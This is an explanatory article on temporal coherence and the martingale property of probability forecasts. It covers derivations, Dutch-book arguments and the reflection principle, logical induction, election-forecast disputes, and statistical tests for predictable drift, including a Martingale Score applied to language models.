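# Temporal coherence and the martingale property of AI forecasts

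## What does it mean for belief revisions to be unpredictable?

Temporal coherence is agreement among the forecasts that one forecaster makes about the same event at different times. Its central requirement, the martingale property, is that the current forecast equals the forecast that the forecaster expects to make next, given what it knows now. In probability theory, a martingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given everything so far, is the current value. A gambler's money behaves this way when the bets are on fair coin tosses, and so does a well-formed probability under conditions set out below. Economists have tested asset prices and human forecasters for this property, and researchers now test language models, which can produce probabilities for almost anything, including events years away.

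### Forecasts, information sets and calibration

A forecast, or belief, is the probability that a forecaster states for an event at a given time. The forecaster may be a person, a prediction market, a statistical program or a language model. For a language model, "belief" refers only to the model's output, not to an inner state. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado et al., 2025), a study of how language models change their answers as they reason, uses the word in the same restricted sense. A revision is the later forecast minus the earlier one, so a move from 30% to 45% is a revision of +15 points.

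The information set is everything the forecaster can use when it makes a forecast. A person can use memory, notes and the news, while a language model can use the information stored in its weights during training and the text in its prompt. A probability is always relative to an information set, so two forecasters who have seen different information can give 20% and 70% for the same event without either making a mistake.

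Calibration is the most familiar standard for judging forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, about 140 of 200 events forecast at 70% should occur. Checking calibration requires knowing the outcomes, and it doesn't involve comparing a forecast with the same forecaster's earlier forecasts of the same event.

### The derivation

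Let X equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so that the expected value of X is the probability of the event. Write I(t) for the information set at time t, and suppose that the forecaster states the expectation of X given that information:

p(t) = E[X | I(t)]

Suppose also that information only accumulates, so that I(t+1) contains everything in I(t) and whatever arrived in between. The law of total expectation is the rule that an average of group averages, weighted by the size of the groups, equals the overall average. (A school's mean mark is the weighted mean of its classes' mean marks.) Here the groups are the different things the forecaster might learn by t+1, and the rule gives

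E[p(t+1) | I(t)] = E[ E[X | I(t+1)] | I(t) ] = E[X | I(t)] = p(t)

The first and last steps substitute the definition of the forecast, and the middle step is the law of total expectation. Subtracting p(t) from both ends shows that the expected revision is zero. This holds for any kind of evidence and over any interval, whether from today to tomorrow or from today to the day the outcome is known.

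With a single piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up, and an event H, the same law reads

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The present probability is an average of the two values it may change to, weighted by their chances, so the possible rises and falls must balance once they are weighted the same way. For example, a forecaster at 90% may be awaiting a report that has a 96% chance of being favourable and raising the forecast to 93%. If the report is unfavourable, the forecast must fall to 18%. The likely gain of 3 points offsets the unlikely loss of 72, since 0.96 × 3 and 0.04 × 72 are both 2.88. The forecaster can predict that its forecast will probably rise, but revisions are still "unpredictable" in the sense used here, because it cannot predict that the forecast will rise on average.

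Augenblick and Rabin (2019) give a simpler example in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, and later use it to measure how much forecasts move in total. Someone tosses two fair coins, and the event is "two heads". Before the first toss, the right forecast is 25%. It rises to 50% if the first coin lands heads and falls to 0% if it lands tails. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average forecast after the first toss is still 25%. From 50%, the second toss moves the forecast to 100% or 0%, which again average to 50%. An observer who sees heads and then tails reports 25%, 50% and 0%, and each forecast is correct even though the sequence looks like dithering.

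The coins also show why the information set matters. Suppose Anna sees the first coin land heads a minute before Ben does. She then knows that Ben's forecast is about to rise from 25% to 50%. This doesn't count against Ben, because he couldn't have predicted the revision from his own information. Anyone who uses an outside fact to predict revisions must therefore establish that the forecaster knew that fact at the time. The forecaster's own earlier forecasts are a safer choice, because it certainly had those. Augenblick and Rabin state the general result that the product of the next revision and any number computed from the forecasts so far must average zero.

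### The betting argument

The same property also follows if we treat the forecast as a price. Suppose a forecaster is willing to buy or sell, at its current probability, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If it says 50% today but expects to say 60% tomorrow, it is selling a ticket for 50 cents that it expects to buy back for 60. Anyone who notices can buy today and sell tomorrow, gaining ten cents a ticket on average. Anyone who can predict a fall can profit by selling today and buying back tomorrow.

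*Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms, 2006) gives an argument based on sure gains rather than average gains, which still carry risk. Today's price must lie within the range of tomorrow's possible prices. If every possible price tomorrow were above today's, buying now would guarantee a profit. This condition still allows many prices, so Skyrms adds tickets on tomorrow's forecast. For some value a, one ticket pays $1 if tomorrow's forecast is a, and a second pays $1 if tomorrow's forecast is a and the event also happens. Tomorrow, either both tickets are worthless, or the first is worth $1 and the second is worth $a. To rule out a sure profit, the second must therefore cost exactly a times as much as the first today. This means that the forecaster's present probability for the event, given that tomorrow's forecast is a, must be a. Averaging over the possible values of a gives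 the martingale property.

Suppose a forecaster thinks its forecast tomorrow will be either 80% or 40%, with equal chances. Its only coherent forecast today is 60%, but it forecasts 70%. A trader sells one ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, at 70 cents, for delivery tomorrow. The trader then buys 0.8 of a ticket that pays $1 if tomorrow's forecast is 80%, and 0.4 of a ticket that pays $1 if it is 40%. At 50 cents per ticket, these cost 40 and 20 cents, which leaves ten cents. Tomorrow the trader receives 80 cents if the forecast is 80%, or 40 cents if it is 40%. Either amount is exactly enough to buy back the ticket on the event at the new price, so the trader keeps the ten cents in both cases.

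The derivation from total expectation assumed that the forecaster updates by standard conditioning on its evidence, but the betting argument applies however the forecaster gets from Monday's forecast to Tuesday's. Skyrms was following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who held that people learn in many ways other than by becoming certain of a new proposition. This generality makes the betting argument useful for language models, since nobody can write down the rule by which they revise their forecasts.

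### Where the idea comes from

Skyrms attributes the result to two papers from the early 1980s. The statistician Michael Goldstein published "The Prevision of a Prevision" in 1983, using Bruno de Finetti's word for a person's expectation. "Belief and the Will", published a year later by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, defended what philosophers now call the reflection principle: on the supposition that one's later probability for a claim will be q, one's present probability for it should be q. Skyrms derives the same condition from the pair of tickets.

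Van Fraassen proposed reflection as a requirement of rationality, but it soon met objections from cases where a person foresees being drunk, drugged or forgetful. Goldstein's later position is more cautious. In the lecture slides *Temporal coherence*, he points out that Doctor Jekyll's judgments today and Mister Hyde's tomorrow may each be rational and have nothing to do with each other. Even Bayes' rule does not connect them. The conditional probability of B given A is today's price for a bet on B that the parties call off if A does not occur. It is not the probability that the person will hold after learning A, because by then they may also have had some unsuspected insight.

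Goldstein connects the two dates with a deliberately weak rule, the temporal sure preference principle. If you know now, as a matter of logic, that at some later time you will not strictly prefer option B to option A, then you should not strictly prefer B to A today. He says this is a testable principle that will often seem reasonable, not a requirement of rationality. Troffaes and Goldstein later used a version of it in *Foundations for Temporal Reasoning Using Lower Previsions Without a Possibility Space*, which develops a formal theory that treats future beliefs as random quantities.

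Many people who work on AI know this idea as "conservation of expected evidence", the name Eliezer Yudkowsky used in a 2007 essay. In his example of a witch trial, a court that takes the prisoner's fear as proof of guilt cannot take her calm as proof too. If it did, it would expect to find her guilty whatever it saw, and could have written the verdict before looking at her. LessWrong's reference entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* identifies the principle with the law of total expectation and stresses that it governs the size of updates as well as their direction.

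### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Everything so far concerns what a forecaster should expect of its own revisions. A researcher with a spreadsheet of forecasts instead measures the average of the revisions the forecaster actually made. The two can differ, and discussions of the martingale property often switch between them without notice.

Consider a forecaster that starts each of a long series of similar questions at 80%, although only half of them turn out "yes". For each question it receives one report, which points to the right answer 75% of the time, and it applies Bayes' rule correctly. A favourable report moves its forecast from 80% to 92.3%, and an unfavourable one moves it to 57.1%. It expects a favourable report with probability 65%, and 0.65 × 92.3 + 0.35 × 57.1 is 80, so its expected revision is zero, as it should be. But favourable reports arrive only half the time, so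 its average forecast after the report is 74.7%, a mean revision of about −5 points. With more reports on each question, the average would keep falling towards 50%.

This forecaster is coherent but wrong. No set of bets guarantees a profit against it, as the bets in the ten-cent example did, because its prices at every stage are consistent with each other. A trader who knew the true rate of "yes" answers could still profit on average by selling it tickets at 80 cents and buying them back for less. So the betting argument also has a stronger and a weaker form, and the stronger one, which requires a guaranteed profit, detects only incoherence.

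For the actual revisions to average zero, the forecaster's probabilities have to match real-world frequencies as well as be consistent with one another. Augenblick and Rabin explicitly assume that the starting belief equals the objective probability of the event. He et al. define the property in terms of the average revision at each starting forecast and estimate it across many questions, which makes it a claim about actual averages. A nonzero result can come from bad updating, or from good updating on a prior that does not fit the questions. For example, a forecaster that habitually says 60% about things that happen 90% of the time will revise upward on average even if it updates correctly on the evidence. In the data, this looks the same as a reasoner becoming more confident in its first opinion without good reason. Both are problems with the forecasts, but they need different remedies.

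### Why calibration at each date is not enough

A forecaster can be calibrated on both Monday and Tuesday and still revise its forecasts incoherently between the two. Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". On Monday the forecaster knows all the answers and gives 100% to the 500 true ones and 0% to the rest. By Tuesday it has forgotten them and gives 50% to every question. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, Monday's because they are all correct and Tuesday's because half of the events given 50% do happen. But anyone who has seen Monday's forecasts can predict every revision exactly, since each forecast of 100% falls by 50 points and each forecast of 0% rises by 50 points. If the forecasts were prices, a trader could make 50 cents on each question without risk by selling at $1 on Monday and buying back at 50 cents on Tuesday, or by buying for nothing on Monday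 and selling at 50 cents on Tuesday.

These revisions average zero overall because the 500 falls cancel the 500 rises. The pattern appears only after one sorts the questions by Monday's forecast, so a serious test has to check whether revisions are related to something known beforehand.

A forecaster that assigns 50% to every question on Monday and learns all the answers by Tuesday produces the same two sets of numbers as the one that forgets, in the opposite order. Its calibration on each date is just as good, so checking calibration date by date cannot distinguish the two forecasters. But its revisions satisfy the martingale property, since its forecasts move from 50% to 100% or 0% equally often and nothing in Monday's record indicates which way each will move.

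The forgetful case violates the assumption that information accumulates, because Tuesday's information set did not contain Monday's. This can happen with a language model without any fault in the model. If Monday's prompt includes a document that Tuesday's prompt leaves out, the model has in effect forgotten it, and we should expect a predictable revision.

Full coherence with the world includes calibration. The outcome counts as the last revision, when the forecast becomes 0% or 100%. If revisions from every starting forecast average zero through that last step, then events forecast at 70% must happen 70% of the time.

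### Distant outcomes and forecasters nobody can check

Often nobody can observe that last revision. A forecast about 2045 can't be scored for two decades, and some questions never receive an agreed answer. The earlier revisions can be observed much sooner. Skyrms remarks that tomorrow's price for a ticket will be a settled fact tomorrow, even if nobody ever learns whether the underlying proposition is true, and suggests that probabilities about future probabilities may therefore be less problematic than first-order ones. (His full derivation does assume that the truth comes out eventually, if only on Judgment Day.) If a forecaster's monthly probabilities for 2045 tend to fall after high readings, a year or two of forecasts on enough such questions can reveal the pattern.

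An examiner can test for predictable revisions without knowing the right answer, or even what the evidence was. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of Abigail, whose probability for a Republican victory goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then down to 44%. They look only for regularities that a rational sequence of beliefs would rarely show, so they don't need political experts to judge what each piece of news should have meant to her. This is useful when the forecaster may know more than its examiner, as a language model may well do, having read far more. He et al. also argue for testing models without an answer key, because accuracy on the final answer does not reveal how a model arrived there. Their tests include statements of opinion from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which may have no correct answer to score against.

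Because the test does not use outcomes, it can miss mistaken beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin note that it will not reject a person who reports the correct beliefs for a process other than the one she is watching, since her beliefs are still consistent with Bayesian updating.

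## Which visible trends can a rational forecast show?

The martingale property constrains only the average revision. A forecaster may know that its next revision will be large, for example because a court will rule on Friday, or that the revision will probably be downward. It may even know that a long run of small falls is much more likely than any other path. A graph of its forecasts can therefore show an obvious trend even if the forecasts are rational. Questions with deadlines routinely produce such trends.

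### Events with a deadline

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within 12 months and a constant hazard, which means that its chance of happening in the next month is the same (here about 5.6%) in every month before it happens. The chance of getting through all 12 months without the event is one half, so the chance of getting through six is the square root of one half, or 70.7%. If six months pass quietly, six remain, and the forecast should be 29.3%. At the start, the event also had a 29.3% chance of happening in the first six months, which would have taken the forecast to 100%. The average of the two possible forecasts is the original one:

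0.293 × 1 + 0.707 × 0.293 = 0.5

The same calculation works for any month. After m months without the event, the forecast should be 1 − 2^(−(12 − m)/12).

| Months elapsed | Forecast if the event has not happened | Chance, seen from the start, that it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 40.5% | 15.9% |
| 6 | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| 9 | 15.9% | 40.5% |
| 12 | 0% | 50.0% |

On the first day, the forecaster can be 94% sure that its forecast will be about 3 points lower in a month. There is also a 6% chance that the forecast will jump 50 points, so the expected change is zero. On half of all such questions the event never happens, and the forecast falls from 50% to zero without ever rising. Starting at 30% to anticipate this decline would be too low, because these events happen half the time.

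This applies only if the deadline stays fixed. If someone asks each month about "the next 12 months", the answer should stay at 50% as long as the event hasn't happened, because each question covers a new window. The answers are forecasts of different events, so a difference between them isn't a revision.

The permitted trend can look like a forecasting error if a researcher drops the resolved questions. Of 1,000 such questions, about 293 have resolved "yes" after six months, and 707 are still open with forecasts of 29.3%. A dataset with only the open questions shows an average revision of −20.7 points, which makes the initial forecasts seem far too high. Including the resolved questions, each with a final forecast of 100%, adds 293 rises of 50 points and returns the average to zero. This survivorship bias arises whenever a question leaves the dataset because of its answer.

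Sorting questions by how they turned out has a similar effect. If we look back only at events that happened, a perfectly rational forecaster's probabilities will have risen on average, even though nobody could have predicted the rise beforehand. For a forecast p, the expected next forecast given that the event eventually happens is p + V/p, where V is the variance of the next forecast as seen from today. With two coins and the event "two heads", the forecast starts at 25% and moves to 50% or 0% after the first flip, so V is 0.0625. The formula correctly gives 50%, since every sequence that ends in two heads passes through 50%.

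### Random walks are one kind of martingale

A symmetric random walk moves up or down by the same amount, with equal probability, at every step. Its expected change is zero, so it is a martingale, and many people picture a rational forecast this way. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* uses this model to estimate how often someone's probability of an AI catastrophe should change. A forecast that starts at 50% and moves one point at a time takes 2,500 steps, on average, to reach 0% or 100%, because the variance of the final answer (0.5², or 0.25) must equal the total variance of the steps (0.01², or 0.0001, each). If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, the forecast should have four or five one-point revisions a week.

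A critic replied with another martingale that also starts at 50%. In this one, the catastrophe is equally likely to strike at any time in the next ten years, can't strike after that, and gives no warning. The forecast then falls by about a tenth of a point in a typical quiet week. The expected number of weeks with a revision of more than one point is one half, because the only such revision is the jump when the catastrophe happens. Both forecasters are coherent, but they disagree about how the evidence will arrive, and the martingale property doesn't settle that. Kwa and the critic came to agree on this, though Kwa still thought that small pieces of evidence about AI arrive all the time. His conclusion requires only that small revisions make up a good part of the total variance, not that the forecast follow a random walk.

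### The dispute over predictable updating

Forecasts on deadline questions, which ask whether something will happen by a given date, should decline steadily most of the time. These questions are common on sites like Metaculus, which pools its users' probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky had Metaculus forecasts about AI in mind when he complained in a Facebook post that other people update in "excruciatingly predictable directions", while a better reasoner's beliefs would follow "a random epistemic walk". Other forecasters objected that this was the wrong standard, and they were right about the mathematics.

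Some of the objectors also argued that steady trends are normal even without a deadline. In January 2022, Metaculus users gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Someone who thinks Macron will probably win should also think the next piece of news will probably favour him. Good news might move the forecast to 63% and bad news to 54%, so the expected change is zero if good news is twice as likely as bad. After several pieces of good news, the graph shows a steady climb in which each step was reasonable.

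The example is sound, but it does not show that the current forecast always determines which way the next revision will probably go, as some concluded. That rule holds for the final revision, since a forecast of 60% must end at 100% more often than at 0%. It also holds when each piece of evidence is equally reliable in both directions. It fails for a deadline question that starts at 60%, where the next revision will almost certainly be downward, and for a symmetric random walk at 60%, where up and down are equally likely.

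A weaker form of Yudkowsky's complaint still holds. People often revise their forecasts too slowly, and slow revision produces steady trends more often than correct revision does, so a steady trend is some evidence of slow revision. One participant guessed that a steady trend was perhaps twice as likely under slow revision, but admitted to having made up the number. Evidence that weak isn't enough to conclude from one graph that a forecaster revised too slowly.

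When the consensus moves towards an earlier forecast, that doesn't show the earlier forecast was better. Suppose the consensus correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, while a rival gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the consensus moves towards the rival, who looks prescient. But the rival's average squared error is 0.098, against 0.090 for the consensus, because the rival's extra error on the one miss outweighs the small gains on the other nine.

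Joe Carlsmith's essay "Predictable updating about AI risk" (2023) discusses people who expect to worry more about AI as it gets closer and more vivid, but who still give the risk a low probability today. If they trust their future judgment, they should raise that probability now. Carlsmith adds that a forecast should never have more than a 1/x chance of becoming x times as large. For example, a forecast of 0.01% should have at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 0.1%. If the chance were higher, the average future forecast would exceed 0.01% even if the forecast fell to zero in every other case.

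This limit matters most for people who hold very small probabilities, because a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% feels like almost nothing. The limit doesn't apply directly to falls. A forecast of 10% can have a 60% chance of halving to 5%, as long as it has a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. But the limit does apply to the probability that the event *won't* happen, so someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99% or below.

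### Taleb's case against volatile election forecasts

The best-known attempt to show from forecasters' graphs that their forecasts were irrational concerned the 2016 American presidential election. Taleb (2017), in *Election Predictions as Martingales*, treated a published forecast as the price of a binary option, a contract that pays out only if the candidate wins. This is the usual betting argument for the martingale property. Taleb added that the more uncertain the final vote is, the closer the forecast should be to 50% and the less it should move, even if the polls swing widely. By this standard he found "stark errors" among forecasters, including revisions from 48% to 15%. He later included the argument as a chapter in his book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020).

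For a given lead, more uncertainty about the final vote share pulls the forecast towards 50%. Suppose a candidate is polling at 53% in a two-way race and the uncertainty about the final share follows a bell curve. The candidate's chance of winning is 93% if the standard deviation is 2 points, and 62% if it is 10 points.

It doesn't follow that the forecast will be calmer over the campaign, as Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, pointed out. If opinion is more volatile, the lead itself also moves more. Take an even race in which the vote share follows a random walk, and let σ be the standard deviation of its movement over half the campaign. At the halfway point the candidate's lead over the 50% threshold is σZ, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, and the movement still to come also has standard deviation σ. The chance of winning is therefore

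Φ(σZ / σ) = Φ(Z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The volatility cancels, and Φ(Z) is equally likely to take any value between 0% and 100%. A flawless forecaster of such a race has a one in five chance of being below 10% or above 90% at halfway, however much or little the polls move. FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site that Clayton took to be Taleb's main target, had Hillary Clinton between 55% and 85% over the final five months before the 2016 election. That range is no evidence of error by itself. To get Taleb's flat line, a forecaster would have to keep assuming more volatility than ever appeared.

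Clayton also argued that election forecasts can't be open to arbitrage, since conditional probabilities are automatically martingales relative to the forecaster's own information. This is true for forecasters who actually compute conditional probabilities, but some don't. Andrew Gelman, one of the statisticians behind *The Economist*'s 2020 forecast, discussed the question in a blog post, *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues* (2020). Commenters on the post identified some procedures that break the property. One estimates who would win if the election were today and then shrinks the answer towards 50%. Another plugs each day's polls into a formula fitted to past elections. Polls tend to drift back after a swing, so a forecast that rises with them will predictably fall again. A proper forecast discounts the swing when it first appears. A later post,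 *On the ethics of pollsters or journalists or political scientists betting* (2023), makes the same criticism of simple poll averages used as forecasts.

The part of Taleb's complaint that holds up concerns predictable reversals, not volatility, but it is hard to prove from a single campaign. Several commenters insisted that nobody can tell whether a series is a martingale without knowing the information and the model behind it. Others answered that a forecast that jumps between 1% and 99% every few days is so improbable under any sensible model that we can reject it without knowing either. Real cases fall in between. In 2020 *The Economist*'s forecast started near 50%, rose above 75% for Joe Biden and stayed there, so a trader who bet on a return to 50% would have lost.

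### When today's forecast should not match tomorrow's

Everything so far assumes that the later forecast is trustworthy. The reflection principle, under which a person should adopt the probability they expect to hold later, fails when that assumption is false.

Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, attacked the principle and the betting arguments for it. In his best-known kind of case, a drug makes people confident they can fly. Someone about to take it can predict that their forecast of being able to fly will rise from almost 0% to almost 100%, but it would be irrational to raise it now. Memory loss can cause a predictable fall, as Talbott (1991) showed in *Two principles of Bayesian epistemology*. A woman who has just eaten spaghetti is certain that she did. If she eats it about one night in ten, then in a year, having forgotten the evening, she will put the probability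 that she had it on this date at about 10%. She is right to be certain today even though she can foresee this 90-point fall.

A bookmaker could profit from either person by trading before and after the change. But a bookmaker can also profit from two people who disagree, and nobody concludes that one of them must be irrational. Skyrms (1993) replied to this kind of scepticism that coherence over time applies to a strategy for updating, not merely to a pair of beliefs held on different days. Nobody would choose taking the drug or forgetting the dinner as a strategy for learning. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that, once we drop some doubtful assumptions of infallibility, a person who updates by conditioning on evidence but violates reflection faces no sure loss, while a person who plans to update by any rule other than conditioning still does. Spohn (2023) keeps reflection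 for learning and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

So a predictable revision always shows that something is wrong with the sequence of forecasts, but the error may be entirely in the later one. In the drug case, the remedy is to ignore tomorrow's forecast.

Sometimes two forecasts differ through no fault in either, because the question has changed. Suppose a website asks whether a country will enter a recession this year, and in June it changes the definition from two quarters of falling output to the verdict of an official committee. The May and July forecasts then refer to different events, but the derivation of the martingale property requires the same event throughout. A careful forecaster can partly avoid the problem by forecasting "the site will resolve this question as yes", which includes uncertainty about the definition. The martingale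 property then applies again, including to revisions caused by rule changes.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

In ordinary probability theory, a forecaster can learn only by receiving evidence. For example, the definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7, so a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must already give that claim a probability of 0% or 100%. Anyone who hasn't calculated the digit will sensibly say 10%, then move to 0% or 100% after calculating it. People and computers with limited time often revise their forecasts this way, and the derivation from total expectation doesn't cover these revisions.

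*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends the idea to such reasoners by treating their probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner posts a price for each share every day while a theorem prover slowly works through the proofs. Traders look for patterns in the prices. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader whose strategy a computer can run reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. *Logical Induction* proves that a computable logical inductor exists.

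Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the classical betting argument would be useless here, because a bookmaker who has already calculated the digit can take money from anyone who hasn't. Restricting the traders to fast strategies lets a limited reasoner meet the demand.

One consequence is a theorem called "no expected net update". Write P_n(φ_n) for the price on day n of the nth sentence in a list that a computer can generate quickly, and let f(n) be some later day. Then

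P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)]

where E_n is the reasoner's own expectation on day n, and the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. The later price may reflect new proofs or simply more thinking. Either way, the reasoner can expect to change its mind, but in the long run it can't expect to change it in a particular direction. For the digit of π, a 10% forecast should come with a 10% expectation of ending at 100%.

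The theorem doesn't guarantee that the later forecast will be good. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner at 50% who expects to work out the answer and then go to 0% if the sentence is true and to 100% if it is false. The average is still 50%. A separate "self-trust" theorem rules this out for logical inductors. Roughly, if they suppose that their later probability will be above p, their present probability is at least about p. They can use the later probability only to limited precision, because otherwise they would run into sentences such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below p", which become false as soon as the later probability is high.

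These results all concern the long run, with poor bounds on how quickly the errors shrink, and the algorithm in the proof is far too slow to use. A logical inductor could violate the property badly on any given day, and its prices might retain a pattern that only a very slow computation would reveal. Nobody has shown that people or language models are logical inductors, but the theorem provides a standard for judging them. A reasoner may revise a forecast after further thought alone, and the revision counts against the reasoner only if its average direction was foreseeable.

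## How can predictable drift be detected?

Drift is a revision whose average direction someone could have predicted from earlier information. To look for it, a researcher takes a number that the forecaster already had at time t, multiplies it by the revision that came next, and averages the products over many questions. Write z(t) for the number and r(t+1) = p(t+1) − p(t) for the revision. Under the martingale property,

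E[z(t) × r(t+1)] = 0

Given the information set I(t), z(t) is a constant, so the expected product is z(t) times the expected revision, which is zero. Averaging over all the information sets the forecaster might have had still gives zero.

Economists call z an instrument. Every choice of z gives a valid test, and different choices detect different patterns. Setting z to 1 for every question tests whether the mean revision is zero. z can also be the forecaster's previous revision, its current forecast, or a fact about the question, such as its topic. The volatility test in the next section uses the forecast's distance above or below 50%. The martingale property requires a zero average for every possible z. Nobody can try them all, and a forecaster that passes one test may still fail another.

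### The mean revision

The mean revision is the right statistic for a forecaster that tends to revise in the same direction on every question, such as a model whose probability of "yes" rises whenever it reasons at length. It can also reveal bad starting probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster that started at 60% on questions where "yes" and "no" were equally likely, and then updated correctly on a series of clues. With 100 questions, a test of the mean revision detected the problem 52% of the time. A test based on the previous revision detected it only 6% of the time, about its false alarm rate.

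The ranking reversed for simulated forecasters that started at the right probability but gave too much or too little weight to the evidence or to their earlier beliefs. The test based on the mean revision detected them at most 10% of the time, because their upward and downward errors cancelled. The test based on the previous revision detected them between 14% and 87% of the time with 100 questions, depending on the error.

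The mean revision also depends on how the questions are worded. Suppose a forecaster drifts towards expecting change. If half the questions ask whether a minister will resign and half ask whether a minister will stay, the drift raises the first set of forecasts and lowers the second, leaving a mean revision of zero. A researcher can fix this by recoding the answers so that "yes" always means change, but must first suspect that kind of drift.

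### The previous revision

Suppose some news justifies a move from 40% to 60%, and a cautious forecaster goes to 50% this month and 60% next month. Anyone who saw the first step could have predicted the second. Slow updating like this makes successive revisions positively correlated, while overshooting to 70% and then returning to 60% makes them negatively correlated.

*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) turned this into a test of economic forecasts. It calls a forecast weakly efficient if its revisions are uncorrelated with its past revisions. "Weakly" means that the information set contains only past forecasts, so a forecaster who ignored the news could still pass. The test needs successive forecasts of one event, such as a bank's forecasts of 1986 growth from January, April and July 1985. The same rule applies to forecasts of quantities as to probabilities, provided each forecast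 equals an expected value. An earlier paper, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf), had applied the idea to about 1,200 forecast revisions by four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982.

Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests, meaning that forecasters who had just revised upward tended to revise upward again. The 51 results are probably not independent, since forecasters of the same economy respond to the same news, so the count somewhat overstates the evidence. Forecasters seldom publish many forecasts of one event, so a test on a single event has little power. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed how to gain power by pooling revisions across events. Studies of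 language models usually need to pool revisions too, because they tend to have many questions and few forecast dates.

Testing for a correlation between neighbouring revisions can miss predictable drift. A forecast that falls by exactly two points every month is completely predictable, but the correlation can't show this because it measures departures from the average revision, and here every revision equals the average. It can also miss an error that takes three months to reverse. Augenblick and Rabin point out that it's hard to know in advance how long a "period" should be. The test also needs at least three forecasts of each event, so it can't be used in an experiment that records only one forecast before some reasoning and one after.

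Textbook versions of the test also go wrong when the forecasts are probabilities. Forecasts close to 0% or 100% usually move very little, so small revisions tend to follow small revisions. Formulas that assume equally variable revisions then give false alarms. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated a perfectly rational forecaster on 100 questions, an ordinary correlation test with a nominal 5% error rate found a false violation 67% of the time, and two standard tests that use several past revisions found one every time. Regressing each revision on the one before, with standard errors that allow for unequal variability, brought the false alarm rate back to 5%.

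Forecasts on deadline questions pass the test as long as the data include the resolved questions. If the data omit those, only the downward revisions remain, so the average product of successive revisions is positive.

### The current forecast

He and colleagues use the current forecast as z. Their Martingale Score is the slope of a straight line through the revisions. For question i, let p_i be the earlier forecast and r_i the revision. The line is

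r_i = a + M × p_i + e_i

where a is the intercept, M is the Martingale Score, and e_i is the part of the revision that the line doesn't explain. Ordinary least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared e_i, gives

M = Σ (p_i − p̄)(r_i − r̄) / Σ (p_i − p̄)²

where p̄ and r̄ are the averages over all questions. Under the martingale property the expected value of M is zero, and M approaches zero as the number of questions grows.

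Suppose a model revises its forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to 17%, 39%, 61% and 83%. The revisions are −3, −1, +1 and +3 points, so their mean is zero. The earlier forecasts differ from their own mean, 50%, by −30, −10, +10 and +30 points. Multiplying each difference by its revision and adding the products gives 200, and the squared differences add up to 2,000, so M is 200/2,000, or +0.1. Forecasts therefore tend to move one point further from 50% for every ten points they already differ from it. The mean revision doesn't detect this entrenchment because the upward and downward revisions cancel out.

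The table compares this case with three other sets of revisions from the same starting forecasts. (Four questions would prove nothing in practice, so each number should be read as the average of a large group.)

| 20, 40, 60 and 80% become | Mean revision | Martingale Score |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 39, 61 and 83% | 0 | +0.1 |
| 23, 43, 63 and 83% | +3 points | 0 |
| 20, 42, 64 and 86% | +3 points | +0.1 |
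| 24, 36, 56 and 84% | 0 | 0 |

If every forecast rises by three points, the slope is zero and only the mean shows the drift. If the forecasts become 20, 42, 64 and 86%, the slope is the same +0.1 as in the first example, but the 40% forecast has moved towards 50%. To show entrenchment, a researcher therefore needs both a positive score and a line that crosses zero near 50%. If the forecasts become 24, 36, 56 and 84%, the extreme forecasts rise and the middling ones fall, and both statistics are zero. A straight line can't capture this pattern, but anyone who knew it could predict every revision. The martingale property requires a zero average revision at every starting forecast, a stronger condition than a zero slope. With enough data, a researcher can test it more fully by averaging the revisions within bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.

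A negative score means that high forecasts tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. The score is −1 if later forecasts are unrelated to earlier ones, as with the forgetful forecaster in the first section. Random noise in the earlier forecasts also makes the score negative.

He and colleagues considered predicting only the direction of each revision, up or down, but rejected this because it ignores the size of revisions and gave erratic results. A test of direction alone would also count some rational forecasts as violations, because a rational forecast can be far more likely to rise than to fall, as in the first section's example of the forecaster awaiting a report.

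### Information from outside the forecasts

Suppose a model's forecasts about AI rise by 4 points on average while its forecasts about sport fall by 4, with equal numbers of each and the same range of starting forecasts. The mean revision and the Martingale Score are both zero, but averaging the revisions for AI questions separately shows the drift. In this example, z is 1 for an AI question and 0 for any other, but it could also be the question's length, the month, or the price in a prediction market.

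These tests come closer to Nordhaus's full idea of efficiency, under which a forecast uses all the information available when the forecaster makes it. But they can mislead if the forecaster didn't have the information being tested, as in the first section's example of Anna and Ben. The topic is always safe to test because the forecaster can read it in the question, but a market price is safe to test only if the forecaster could see it.

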